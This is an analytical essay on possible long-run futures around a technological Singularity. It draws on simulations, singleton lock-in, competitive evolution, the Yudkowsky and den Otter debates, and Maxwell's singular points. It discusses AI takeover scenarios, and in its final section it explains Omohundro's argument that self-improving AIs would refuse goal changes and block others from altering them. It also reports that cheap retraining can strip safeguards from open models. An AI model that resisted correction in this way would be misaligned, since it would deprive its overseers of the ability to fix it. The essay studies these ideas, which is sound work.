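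In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated this kind of history. They were partly interested in why nobody has detected signals from other civilisations, since a civilisation that keeps collapsing would be silent for much of the time. They took ten scenarios for Earth's next 1,000 years from earlier work and ran each 200 times with small random changes to the settings.

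In the model, a civilisation begins with a stock of resources. Each year it uses up a fixed amount of them, and its technology improves by a fixed amount. It collapses when the resources run out or when a random disaster strikes, which has a set chance of happening each year. It then loses some of its technology and lies dormant for several decades before recovering part of its original resources and starting again.

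| Scenario | Kind of society | Result over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | Egalitarian, with abundant resources | Never collapses |
| Out of Eden | People live in harmony with nature and machines | Never collapses |
| Transhumanism | Technologically integrated and post-biological | No collapse in about two-thirds of runs |
| Deus Ex Machina | Expands its technology aggressively | About 1.5 collapses; active 91% of the time |
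| Ouroboros | Grows, collapses and regrows | About 2 collapses; active 87% of the time |
| Sword of Damocles | High technology and high risk | About 4.5 collapses |
| Living with the Land | Low-impact, with tight ecological limits | About 6.6 collapses; active 38% of the time |
| Restoration | Rebuilding after an earlier collapse | About 7.5 collapses; active 57% of the time |
| Big Brother is Watching | Authoritarian and short of resources | Nearly 10 collapses |
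| Wild West | Competitive, fragmented and short of resources | Collapses in every run |

The settings explain most of these results. Golden Age and Out of Eden use up no resources and face no random disasters, so nothing in the model can make them collapse. Transhumanism has ample resources and a 0.05% yearly chance of disaster. That risk alone gives it about a 61% chance of getting through a thousand years, close to what the simulation found.

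Simple arithmetic gives the timing of the collapses in Ouroboros, the oscillating scenario. It begins with 800 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so it collapses after about 615 years. It then stays dormant for 70 years and recovers 35% of its original stock, or 280 units, which last another 215 years. The second collapse comes in about year 900. If the simulation continued, these rules would produce another collapse every 285 years forever.

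Blanco and colleagues say that their settings for collapse and recovery are internally consistent assumptions, not observations. For example, they assumed that societies with widely shared government could be more resilient, and chose settings to match. Their concluding suggestion that a civilisation's fate depends less on luck than on design therefore partly reflects how they set up the scenarios.

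A more basic limitation is that the model cannot produce either of Yudkowsky's two end-states. Recovery follows every collapse in its equations, so nobody goes extinct. Technology grows linearly, and the simulation leaves out any transformation that post-biological intelligence might bring, even in the scenario called Transhumanism. The simulation can still help people decide what to protect. The share of resources that a society recovers after a collapse and how fast it uses them up usually mattered most, which favours precautions such as seed vaults and stores of practical knowledge. In Sword of Damocles, the yearly risk of disaster mattered more.

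### Rule without rivals

A singleton, in Bostrom's term, is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own position. That agency could be a democratic world government, a dictator or a dominant AI. A singleton might encourage research, but if it forbade further development, it could create a technological plateau that seems very unlikely in a world of competing states.

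Competition makes it risky for a country to give up useful technology, because it may fall behind countries that keep it. A world government has no such rivals. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on why global totalitarian rule could be more stable than the national kind. Without an outside world for comparison, its leaders would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible. They could no longer borrow ideas from freer countries, but they would not need to, since they could stagnate without falling behind. Stagnation might even help them, because a rule against all change is easier to follow than a rule against only those changes that threaten the regime.

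In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom imagined a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and uses advanced surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. He also noted that progress could stop without any world government. Many regions have struggled to build institutions that support growth, and some have stood still or gone backwards for long periods. Local stagnation has usually ended when outsiders arrived with new ideas or better weapons, but a world that had stagnated everywhere would have no outsiders.

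Several things could still bring down a world regime. Leaders die, and their successors may want something else. Officials may split into factions, or researchers may work in secret. Assadi cites Hanson's suggestion that a world government would "rot", as firms, legal systems and software seem to, because no competitor would force it to perform well. Even a million years of world government would be a tiny fraction of the time before Earth stops supporting life.

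New technology might remove some of these weaknesses. Leaders who did not age could stay in office indefinitely. Assadi defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people can. AGI might enforce a regime's rules without needing to be paid, persuaded or replaced by a new generation.

This possibility is a form of lock-in, in which a regime, a set of values or some other state of affairs becomes practically impossible to reverse. Writers differ over how long lock-in has to last. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of the group Formation Research, uses the term for features of the world that stay stable for centuries, millennia or longer. A regime that fell after 500 years would meet that definition, but it would only have delayed whatever came next.

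A temporary regime can also become a permanent one. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". His example is a world government whose leaders entrench their power for a limited time, which they can then use to entrench it for longer. Suppose a regime has a 20% chance of falling in its first century. If that risk stays constant, the regime has about an 11% chance of lasting a thousand years and will certainly fall eventually. If its leaders learn enough to halve the risk every century, the chance that it never falls is about 65%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a regime can last for ever even if it is vulnerable at the start.

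Permanent rule by a singleton, a single power governing the whole world, is the strongest candidate for an end-state that is neither extinction nor a Singularity. No state has ever ruled the whole world, so there is no historical evidence of how long one would last. Yudkowsky argued against any such alternative because in a large enough group somebody will always do the dangerous thing, but a government able to watch everyone could stop that person. He also did not explain why the dictatorship he thought nanotechnology might bring would not last.

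### A future that nobody chooses

A world without a singleton might be stable because nobody has enough control to change its direction. Assadi calls this an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Competition alone does not make a future evolutionary, because a government that sets up a market to get certain results has chosen those results.

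His main historical example is agriculture. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than the people they displaced. Most people would probably not have chosen this exchange for humanity, but Stone Age societies had no way to decide together.

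Something similar could happen to digital minds. If they could easily copy and modify themselves, those that worked hardest or reproduced fastest might displace the rest. Assadi mentions an extreme possibility, raised by Bostrom, that digital minds lose conscious experience because it does not help them compete. In space, settlers who used resources only to expand further might gradually outcompete those who also used them for other things.

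Two things could make this condition last. If technology stopped advancing, the practices most competitive at that level of technology could remain dominant indefinitely. Competition could also change what people or machines want, so that even if they later gained control of their future, they would choose it according to values that competition had produced.

Assadi identifies three conditions that might prevent this. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but have unwanted long-term results. Strong coordination could achieve the same without a central ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing by limiting licences and dividing the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for their starting places, moved along one spot each day, and policed the system themselves. The third condition is a strong advantage for defence, which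 would let a community ignore its competitors and still survive. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands had this protection until farming societies built ships that could reach them.

Coordination between countries is harder than coordination between fishers. Two countries that agree one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war over some territory could avoid the war by giving that country 60% of the land. But the weaker country couldn't be sure that its rival, strengthened by the extra land, wouldn't later try to take more. Assadi discusses remedies that could make promises easier to trust, such as money held in escrow and robots that enforce treaties. Technology could also make promises easier to fake. He describes a 2015 programming contest about nuclear disarmament, whose winner wrote innocent-looking code that would let a country pass off an object with very little nuclear material as a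 warhead.

He then turns the three conditions into a lower limit on probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Assadi does not put numbers into the formula. If these probabilities are 60%, 70% and 50%, the result is at least 21%, before allowing for the chance that extinction or an AI takeover happens first. If that chance is 20%, the result falls to about 17%.

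Assadi concludes that people should dismiss an evolutionary future only if they are very confident that at least one of the safeguards will exist. But fairly moderate beliefs can produce that confidence. A person who gives each safeguard a 79% chance, assuming the earlier ones have failed, gets a lower limit of less than 1% for the probability of an evolutionary future.

The limit also depends on Assadi's explicit assumption that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three safeguards are missing. If competition might happen to produce something people would have chosen anyway, the product needs a fourth probability, which lowers the figure. But a world government might collapse or fail to use its power, which would push the true probability above the limit.

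There is evidence against the pessimistic view. Modern societies keep many customs that seem to put them at a disadvantage, and some political constitutions and religious practices have lasted for centuries. Assadi replies that most people now live far above subsistence and that technology changes too fast for the most competitive institutions to take over, but neither condition has to last. His argument gives strong reason to count competition among the possible futures, but it does not establish how likely that future is.

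### Several outcomes called a Singularity

Another problem with the original pair is that "Singularity" covers very different outcomes for the people involved, depending on what the greater-than-human intelligence does once it arrives.

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky thought humanity's fate would depend on whether superintelligences needed atoms for anything, valued people, and would upgrade people by force. If they needed atoms and did not value people, he wrote, "we're dead". If they valued people and were willing to use force, everyone would become superintelligent. If they valued people but would not force them, people might live in simulated worlds until they were ready to change. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions and said he had no idea of the answers. He therefore already counted human extinction among the forms a Singularity could take.

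He gave a "moderate probability" to superintelligences escaping this universe and leaving humanity untouched. Such a Singularity would not be an end-state for people, who would be roughly where they were before, with the same weapons and the same ability to build another AI.

Bostrom separated these outcomes in 2002 by asking what humanity would lose. He divided existential risks into four classes:

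- **Bangs**: intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster.
- **Crunches**: human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity.
- **Shrieks**: a posthuman world arises but achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers**: a posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses almost everything people value.

Superintelligence can lead to three of Bostrom's four categories. It causes a bang if its makers tell it to solve a mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into a calculating machine to do so. It causes a shriek if it takes over and carries out faulty goals, or if a small group uses it to impose its own values on everyone. Evolutionary pressure among posthuman minds could produce a whimper, which is close to Assadi's evolutionary future. Only a crunch rules out a Singularity, more or less by definition, and Bostrom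 thought crunches much less likely than bangs.

In one of the futures Nick Bostrom calls "shrieks", an uploaded person improves himself until he is far more intelligent than everyone else, then prevents anyone from following. The resulting world may reflect only that person's preferences. This scenario resembles den Otter's ambition. He would have seen it as winning the race if he were the uploaded person, but almost everyone else might see it as permanent defeat.

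More recent work focuses on futures in which humanity survives but things go badly. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, by MacAskill, argues that our actions can have lasting effects even when they don't change the risk of extinction. This is because of path dependence, which means that early events continue to influence what happens much later. He expects that several developments fairly likely within our lifetimes could have such effects, including institutions enforced by AGI, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first beings who never die. People might also design new kinds of beings or change themselves in lasting ways. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he writes that he is not very confident these events will occur, but thinks they are likely enough to make steering them in better directions very valuable.

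Some of these developments might not require superintelligence. A human dictator might lock in bad values with surveillance and AI no more capable than people, while a superintelligence might lock in the values of whoever built it. The same kind of outcome can therefore occur with or without a Singularity:

| Outcome for people | Without a Singularity | After a Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | An engineered virus kills everyone | A superintelligence uses people's atoms for something else |
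| Permanent tyranny | A world government watches everyone and bans research | A small group sets the goals of the first superintelligence |
| A direction nobody chose | Population growth returns most people to subsistence | Digital minds compete until they lose what made their lives worthwhile |
| Lasting prosperity | People control dangerous technology and leave superintelligence unbuilt | A superintelligence values people and protects them |

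A future could include both human extinction and a Singularity, or neither, because extinction is about whether people survive and a Singularity is about what kinds of minds come to exist. Yudkowsky's view in 2000 that the kind of Singularity was a secondary question makes sense only if a typical Singularity is much better for people than the alternatives. If a large share of possible Singularities would kill everyone or preserve bad values forever, the kind of Singularity matters as much as whether one happens.

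## What it means to command a future rather than choose one

How much people should plan around the kind of Singularity depends on how much they can influence it. The 1998 debate was about whether people can command a future or only choose one. Together, "command" and "choose" cover four different abilities.

| Ability | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting an outcome | Knowing how likely it is | An astronomer forecasts an eclipse |
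| Shifting the odds | Making one outcome more likely relative to others | A vaccination campaign makes an epidemic less likely |
| Shaping an outcome | Influencing its details | A town's founders lay out its streets |
| Fixing an outcome | Settling its details in advance, whatever others do | The maker of a music box decides every note it will play |

A person can have some of these abilities without the others. Astronomers can predict eclipses but cannot affect them, and a gambler who loads a die shifts the odds without knowing how the next throw will land. Fixing an outcome is the hardest, because it requires knowing what one's actions will cause and stopping anyone else from interfering.

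Shaping a future means shifting the odds among more specific outcomes. "A Singularity" is one outcome if we describe it loosely, but many if we also specify whether people survive and who governs them. Someone who makes survival more likely is shifting the odds toward some of these outcomes. Choosing therefore gradually becomes commanding as the description gets more detailed and the probability gets closer to 100%. A person who could make one future almost certain, down to its small details, would command it, even though it had always been one of the possible futures.

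### Where the two men stood

Yudkowsky did not claim in 1998 to know how a Singularity would turn out. When den Otter objected that they could not rely on surviving one, Yudkowsky replied that they could not assume a 90% chance of survival but could behave as if they had it. He thought the only decision anyone could make effectively was between war and a Singularity. If war was the only alternative, a lower chance of survival would not have changed the decision.

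So he believed that people could shift the odds between extinction and a Singularity, but not shape the Singularity itself. That is why he said he could not command the future even with a seed AI's source code. Whoever had that code could decide whether and when to run it, which might give them more influence over the odds than any person has ever had. They could also rewrite the AI's goals, so his remark makes sense only if such rewriting has little lasting effect.

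In March 2000, Yudkowsky listed among his points of agreement with den Otter that nobody can coerce a sufficiently advanced mind, even by writing its source code. Den Otter planned to command the future by becoming such a mind himself. Yudkowsky thought he simply wanted to be "in the driver's seat", even if it killed him.

Yudkowsky also argued that becoming superintelligent would not be enough. Suppose a thousand people upload themselves and move into space. If attack is easier than defence, they will fight until one of them has everything. To avoid this they need a peace treaty, but they cannot trust one another to enforce it. Yudkowsky expected them to end up building what he called a Sysop, an AI that would protect everyone from everyone else and divide resources equally, much as an operating system manages the programs on a computer. He was already proposing to build a Sysop, so he thought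 people might as well start there. Den Otter objected that a Sysop could change its mind at any time, and that being completely at someone's mercy is never a good idea.

If Yudkowsky was right about the fighting, only the last survivor would command anything. Den Otter was accepting a tiny chance of complete control in place of a larger chance of a good life without it.

By this time Yudkowsky had become more hopeful that people could shape the outcome. In 1998 he had treated the influence of an AI's makers as negligible, but now it was one of the main uncertainties. In a message of 18 March, he wrote that "we win" if people can create a Sysop with stable goals that its makers specify. He put the chance that AI would turn out well at 30%, a figure he admitted he had pulled out of thin air, but he was willing to defend a range of 10% to 70%.

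### Navigation

Yudkowsky's fullest account of choosing is in an appendix to *The Plan to Singularity*, where he calls it navigation. He complained that futurists usually try to predict a single future. In his description, a navigator compares the futures that different actions would make more or less likely.

The underlying method is to calculate an expected value. For each action, estimate the probability of every possible future, multiply it by how good that future would be, and add up the results:

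value of an action = Σ (probability of a future, given the action) × (worth of that future)

His example has two actions:

| | Nanowar | Singularity | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Action 2 | 20% | 45% | 35% |

He gave only the figures for nanowar and the Singularity, and did not say how much each future was worth. Suppose that nanowar is worth 0 and a Singularity is worth 1. In the remaining cases neither has happened yet, and that unresolved world is worth *r*. Then:

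- Action 1 is worth 0.50 + 0.20*r*.
- Action 2 is worth 0.45 + 0.35*r*.

Action 2 cuts the chance of nanowar by ten percentage points, but it also cuts the chance of Singularity by five. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much hope there is for a world that is still undecided. Action 2 is better when 0.15*r* > 0.05, or when *r* > 1/3.

If the undecided world must eventually end in nanowar or a Singularity, *r* is the chance that it ends in a Singularity. With the illustrative hazards used earlier, *r* is 0.83 and action 2 scores higher, 0.74 to 0.67. But in March 1999 Yudkowsky gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of making it. If *r* is 0.30, action 1 scores slightly higher, 0.560 to 0.555, so pessimism about the present world can favour action 1 despite its higher risk of war.

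Nobody should base a decision on a gap that small, and Yudkowsky would not have. He wrote that he had never used the arithmetic, because knowing the relative quantities to within a factor of ten was enough to give clear advice. If minor changes in the estimates changed the advice, navigation was the wrong skill for the decision.

The calculation also gives every Singularity the same value. Suppose a Singularity now has a 30% chance of going well for people, but one after a longer wait has a 60% chance because its makers have learned more. If going well is worth 1 and everything else 0, action 2 is better as long as the undecided world has more than a one-in-six chance of reaching a Singularity. Without that improvement the threshold was one in three, so the case for waiting gets stronger as people can learn more about shaping a Singularity.

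Only the shift in probability counts, so raising the chance of a good outcome from 1% to 6% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 55%. Terrible odds are therefore no reason to give up. Yudkowsky also thought a navigator had to accept every possibility emotionally and plan for any that had a reasonable chance. He had already said in his first post of the 1998 thread that only someone who can accept all possibilities is ready to choose between them.

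He applied this reasoning to people who would rather reach a Singularity by uploading than by AI. Even if uploaded humans made nicer superintelligences, he argued, sabotaging AI research would be irrational, because the infighting would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely. His argument assumes that sabotage hurts both projects. If sabotage lowered the chance of an AI Singularity by 20 points but raised the chance of an uploading one by five, it would make sense to anyone who thought the AI version less than a quarter as good as the uploading one.

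Navigation does not determine what a future is worth, and sometimes the choice between futures depends entirely on their worth. In his message of 18 March 2000, Yudkowsky compared AI and uploading by how many particles of matter each might give den Otter to compute with. AI offered a 10% to 70% chance of 10^47 particles. Uploading offered 10^56, but with a chance of only one in a billion to one in a thousand. He meant this as an argument for AI, but if more particles are proportionally better, uploading wins throughout his own ranges. Even the worst odds for uploading give an expected 10^47 particles, while the best odds for AI give 0.7 × 10^47. Five days earlier, he had rejected that assumption of proportional value, saying that nobody can have a thousand times as much fun with a thousand times as much mass. That is plausible, but someone as ambitious as den Otter might not have agreed.

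### Which possibilities already exist?

Yudkowsky had also said in 1998 that he could not add new possibilities. Taken literally, this is true of everyone, because whatever happens must have been possible. If den Otter became a superintelligence and arranged the Solar System to suit himself, he too would be picking one of the physically possible futures. So the literal claim does not show that people cannot command the future.

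A more useful definition would be that a possibility exists only if somebody could now take steps that give it a real chance. In this sense, people often create possibilities. A trip to the Moon would have broken no law of physics in 1900, but nobody could have decided to make one. Sixty years later, a president could choose to send people there because rockets, computers and a space agency existed.

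One of Yudkowsky's rules of navigation was "Before you can create X, you must create the potential for X." He used it to argue for founding a Singularity Institute instead of relying on part-time volunteers. With only two full-time programmers, the institute might at first seem to achieve little more than the volunteers, but it could receive grants and donations, support continuous work and grow. The Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000.

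He had similar ideas for surviving a disaster, which would give people choices they would otherwise lack. Engineers could design space stations before nanotechnology arrived, so that people could launch them soon afterwards, ideally before anyone had built military nanotechnology. A time capsule or an archive in Australia might preserve knowledge of AI and computing through a nuclear war, which could change the race between AI and nanotechnology when the survivors rebuilt.

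Yudkowsky was less interested in changing political institutions. Another of his rules, which he called Clemmensen's Law, holds that the existing system is good enough to reach a Singularity and that the upheaval from any radical change would probably delay it. His own version was "Don't meddle." So he thought a new research institute could make more futures possible, but that trying to reform society was mostly a distraction.

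When he talked about possibilities, he may have meant the narrower claim that once a Singularity begins, its own forces allow only a few outcomes, and nothing its makers do can give any other outcome an appreciable chance. If that were true, they could not command it. But this is a prediction about superintelligences, much the same as his claim that external factors matter far more than initial conditions. He cannot use the distinction between choosing and commanding to support that prediction, because the distinction matters only if the prediction is true.

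### Maxwell's singular points

The instability that Yudkowsky saw in civilisation has a mixed effect on human influence. In his 1873 *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will*, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell called a condition stable if a tiny change now makes only a tiny difference later, and unstable if a tiny change can make a large difference within a limited time.

Maxwell used the term "singular points" for places where a very small cause can have a large effect. A rock that frost has loosened may rest on a mountainside until the slightest touch sends it down. A person on a watershed may descend into one valley rather than the other because of a deviation too small to notice. Almost all the energy of the rock's fall comes from its height rather than the touch, so the size of the result bears no fixed relation to the effort.

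He thought that all great human achievements depend on taking advantage of such moments, and that nobody could predict what would happen at one without perfect information. Sensitivity explains both, because it magnifies accidental pushes as well as deliberate ones.

Suppose someone pushes a balanced rock towards the eastern valley while wind and vibration push it randomly east or west. If the random pushes follow a bell curve, the chance that the rock goes east depends only on how strong the deliberate push is compared with their typical size, or standard deviation:

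| Deliberate push, compared with random pushes | Chance that the rock goes east |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One-tenth as strong | 54% |
| Equally strong | 84% |
| Twice as strong | 98% |

Larger consequences do not make a future easier to steer. In an unstable situation, a small action can have enormous consequences, but controlling the outcome requires influence stronger than the disturbances that nobody can foresee, including the actions of rivals.

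Control also weakens if one watershed leads to another. Someone with an 84% chance of getting the intended result at each watershed has less than a one-in-five chance of getting it at ten in a row. So Yudkowsky could have been right that people can influence whether civilisation reaches a Singularity but not what happens inside it. Vinge's avalanche poses the same difficulty.

Maxwell thought that singular points are isolated, and that between them people can often predict crowds from statistics and individuals from their settled characters. If history is similar, people may have a great deal of influence over civilisation in a few short periods and very little in others.

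Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* applies Maxwell's idea to creating AI that is comprehensively more intelligent than humans. It defines the Singularity partly as an event whose outcomes are practically impossible to foresee, and concludes that people need to act before it passes beyond their influence. They would have no reason to prefer one action to another if they could foresee nothing about the outcome. But one of the paper's own examples shows that an event can be unpredictable in some ways and predictable in others. Everyone can predict that a nuclear bomb with a random trigger will be devastating when it explodes, even though nobody can say when that will be. To shift the odds, people need to know only which outcomes their actions make more likely.

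Maxwell also mentions gun-cotton, an explosive whose behaviour chemists did not fully understand. They cared less about predicting when it would explode than about finding a kind that had never exploded under given conditions, even with small irregularities in its manufacture and storage. Making something stable in this way takes less foresight than steering it while it is unstable. But the chemists needed many long experiments, in which they could accept losing some gun-cotton, and nobody can experiment on a whole civilisation that way.

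### If every route leads to the same place

Stability can limit people's influence as well. If all superintelligences end up with the same goals wherever they start, their makers might be able to predict the result but could not change it. If small differences keep growing, the makers' choices greatly affect the result, but they cannot predict how. In 1998, Yudkowsky mostly expected the first outcome, because he thought improving minds would discover the same moral truths.

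The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, treated this as an open question. A Transcension, in his terms, is a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind brought about by technology, and a Singularity is a particularly fast one. He listed three possibilities:

- There are many different outcomes, and what people do now affects which one occurs.
- Mind and reality settle into the same basic condition whatever people do now.
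- Humanity enters a realm that plenty of other minds already occupy, and how it gets there makes no significant difference to that realm.

He said he had no idea how likely each of these was. People have to decide whether a Transcension is better than the alternative and, if the route makes a difference, which kind to aim for.

We have reason to try to steer a Singularity even if we are unsure whether people's choices affect how it turns out. Suppose that five extra years of design work would raise the chance of a good outcome by ten percentage points if those choices matter, and would achieve nothing if they don't. If the risk of extinction is 0.2% a year, the delay would lower the chance of a good outcome by at most about one percentage point. The work is worth doing if there is more than a 10% chance that the choices matter.

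Goertzel saw two strong options, which he called "AI Big Brother" and "AI Buddha". Big Brother would be an AI dictator that kept the peace and stopped people from creating dangerous technology. The Buddha would repeatedly improve itself and become vastly superintelligent, guided by a principle he called Voluntary Joyous Growth. He tentatively preferred the Buddha, but wanted much more research on simpler AIs to understand the risks of both.

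Voluntary Joyous Growth means maximising happiness, growth and choice. An AI that cared only about happiness might fill the universe with nothing but a single wave of bliss. To rule this out, Goertzel added growth, by which he meant an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. He added choice because an AI might still decide that it had better uses for the matter in human bodies. Even then, people would have no veto, because when two beings want incompatible things, the principle favours the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth overall. The makers of such an AI would set a direction for the future but leave nearly all its details open.

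Goertzel thought some ethical principles might be attractors, meaning patterns that tend to arise in a system from many different starting points. His example was a moderate level of compassion, which probably evolved because members of small tribes survived better when they kept one another alive. But building a principle into an AI makes little difference if it would arise anyway, and a principle that is not an attractor may not last. The makers have most influence when there are several attractors and the starting point helps determine which one the system reaches. Goertzel allowed that attractors might contradict each other, though he did not know what would determine which prevailed. In that case the makers would be choosing between possibilities that already exist, which is all that Yudkowsky had said people could do.

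Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), a more recent case for shaping the future, starts from the claim that some actions have "predictably path-dependent effects on the long-run future". The effects must be both predictable and path-dependent. A nudge to Maxwell's rock determines where it ends up, but nobody can predict where. If every superintelligence reaches the same goals, people may be able to predict the outcome but not change it. Forethought describes its proposals as potential actions that it has not examined deeply.

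### Choosing again and again

In *Which Future?*, Michael Nielsen (2026) gives an example of people who controlled whether something happened but not what it was like. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb called Castle Bravo. Its designers expected 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would stay inert. The fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Physicists had been right on the more important question of whether a thermonuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, having calculated in 1946 that it would not.

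Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues against techno-determinism, the view that the way people explore possible technologies is nearly inevitable. He accepts that this may be true of simpler technologies. But the number of possible designs grows exponentially as technology advances, so people will never invent most of them, and their ideas and institutions affect which ones they do invent. Bostrom's conjecture that continued research will eventually provide every important basic capability could still be true, because many different designs can provide the same capability. Nielsen's argument is therefore a better reason to think people can influence what kind of superintelligence they build than to think they can avoid building one.

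Nielsen is less optimistic about the safeguards that developers build into their models. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on roughly 128,000 genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans. As a result, the model was very bad at designing human viruses. But the developers released it openly, and Nielsen thinks others could almost certainly undo this precaution quickly with further training. He cites an experiment in which researchers retrained an open language model for only a few hundred dollars, making it far more helpful for producing agents that could cause a pandemic. In these cases external factors do outweigh initial conditions, because other people can change the model without it having to reason its way to new goals.

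Nielsen compares relying on such safeguards to relying on safe matches to prevent fires. Societies protect themselves with better building materials, fire codes, and ways to detect and respond to fires. The United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety in 2014. Like the chemists who worked on gun-cotton, people who make buildings less flammable do not need to predict where the next spark will come from.

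This kind of protection is expensive, and Nielsen doubts that companies will provide enough of it. Airlines have strong reasons to prevent crashes, and deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. Markets do worse when harm takes a long time to appear or falls on people who are not customers, and he expects many of the dangers from superintelligence to be like this. Surveillance has often helped make other technologies safer, but it gives the watchers power over everyone else. He says nobody is close to a convincing programme for dealing with these problems.

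He does not think people could solve the problem once and for all. Superintelligences that wiped out humanity would have to worry about more powerful successors of their own, so any society that wants to flourish must keep finding ways to protect itself. If he is right, no generation can settle the future for later ones, although each can affect the choices they will have. But his argument assumes that successors will keep appearing, and a singleton that could prevent them would not have to solve the problem again.

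## Whether values set at the start survive greater intelligence

The builders of a superintelligence can shape the future far more if it keeps the goals they give it. If it discards those goals as it becomes more intelligent, they may control little beyond when it is built. In 1998 Yudkowsky was almost certain that it would discard them. Ten years later he believed nearly the opposite, and the usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity now relies on something close to his later view.

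### Why imposed goals were supposed to fade

Yudkowsky's case is in the part of *Singularity Analysis* about the motives of superintelligences. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. Moral questions have true answers.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind will discover them.
3. A mind that knows them will act on them.
4. Goals that people imposed without any such justification will fade as the mind redesigns itself.

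Yudkowsky did not claim to know what is objectively worth pursuing, but the most plausible candidate he could think of was the experience of pleasure. Until an AI found the answer, it would act on what he called interim goals. He gave a "moderate probability" that it would become certain that nothing has any value and stop acting. He thought people could leave this possibility out of their plans, because if nothing matters, it makes no difference what they do.

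To explain the fading, he imagined an AI with some arbitrary goals and some rational ones. Each redesign changes how the AI thinks and what it knows, so it has to check again whether its goals still make sense. Arbitrary goals have no support beyond themselves, so nothing will bring them back once they are lost, whereas an AI that lost a rational goal by accident could presumably work it out again. Even a small risk at each redesign adds up. A goal with a 1% chance of fading each time has a 37% chance of lasting through 100 redesigns and less than a 1% chance of lasting through 500.

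As evidence, he wrote that slightly more intelligent humans have long replaced the goals that evolution gave them with their own, and that he would not hesitate to lose his own arbitrary goals. But people who override their evolved desires have chosen very different lives, including those of monks and stockbrokers. Their example suggests that intelligence can weaken inherited goals, but it doesn't show that intelligent minds all move towards the same new ones.

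Yudkowsky gave an 85% chance that there is some point beyond which rational goals are certain to win, at least in seed AIs that people could design. Even if there is no such point, he thought it "near-certain" that rational goals would win. If near-certain means 95%, imposed goals had a 0.75% chance of surviving. In the earlier example, five extra years of design work were worth the delay only if there was more than a 10% chance that people's choices affect how a Singularity turns out, so Yudkowsky's odds would not justify the delay.

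Later in 1998 he defended this view against Bostrom on the Extropians list. Bostrom granted that a sufficiently intelligent being should be able to tell good from bad, but said it might not act on that knowledge, since some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. Bostrom wanted the makers of a superintelligence to build in strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival.

Yudkowsky replied that the makers might choose the wrong values, or values that conflict. He asked Bostrom to define "human", since an AI with too rigid a definition might keep people alive forever while forbidding them to change. He wanted to program an AI to look for correct answers instead of giving it a particular set. Errors in its first instructions might then build up, but he hoped they would cancel out. He seems not to have noticed how much he conceded by allowing that errors might build up, because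 initial conditions would then matter enormously, even though nobody could predict their effects.

He gave imposed goals a 1% chance of bringing people to "paradise" if the alternative was extermination. Even then, someone would have to stop humans from enhancing their own intelligence or impose the same goals on them. He thought making imposed goals last in a human mind was a hundred times less likely, or one chance in 10,000.

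This was a problem for den Otter as well. He wanted to become a superintelligence so that he would not have to trust one, but he would control the future only if he kept his goals after the change. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky made fun of people who expected their future selves to still enjoy chocolate. If greater intelligence eliminates arbitrary goals, it should eliminate den Otter's too.

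### Why an agent might guard its goals

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, supplied the main argument on the other side. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, maintained that almost all self-improving systems would protect their goals from modification. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute presentation in Memphis, gives a short version of the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

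1. An intelligent system chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goals.
2. If it can rewrite its own software, changing its goals is one of the actions open to it.
3. It must judge that action before taking it, by the goals it has at the time.
4. A later version with different goals would do less for the present ones and might work against them.
5. So the system will normally refuse to change its goals, and will try to stop anyone else from changing them.

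Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books and is deciding whether to adopt the goal of burning them. It expects to save a million books if it stays as it is and none if it changes. The future book-burner would be delighted with the change, but the agent makes the decision while it still loves books, so it refuses. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) makes the same point with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill he knew would make him want to kill people.

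This reasoning contradicts the claim that unsupported goals fade. A goal can last without a good justification, as long as the agent acts on it and can foresee the effects of changing itself. The AI could also keep a copy of its goals and check each new version of itself against that copy before letting it run, so a goal that dropped out in one redesign need not be lost.

Yudkowsky and colleagues suggest that a self-improving AI might have to make a million consecutive changes to its code without a disaster. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals have only a 37% chance of surviving all the changes. For a 90% chance, the AI must cut the risk to about one in ten million per change. These odds depend on the risk staying constant, but an AI that grows more intelligent may also get better at checking its work. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with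 every redesign, the goals have about a 98% chance of surviving indefinitely.

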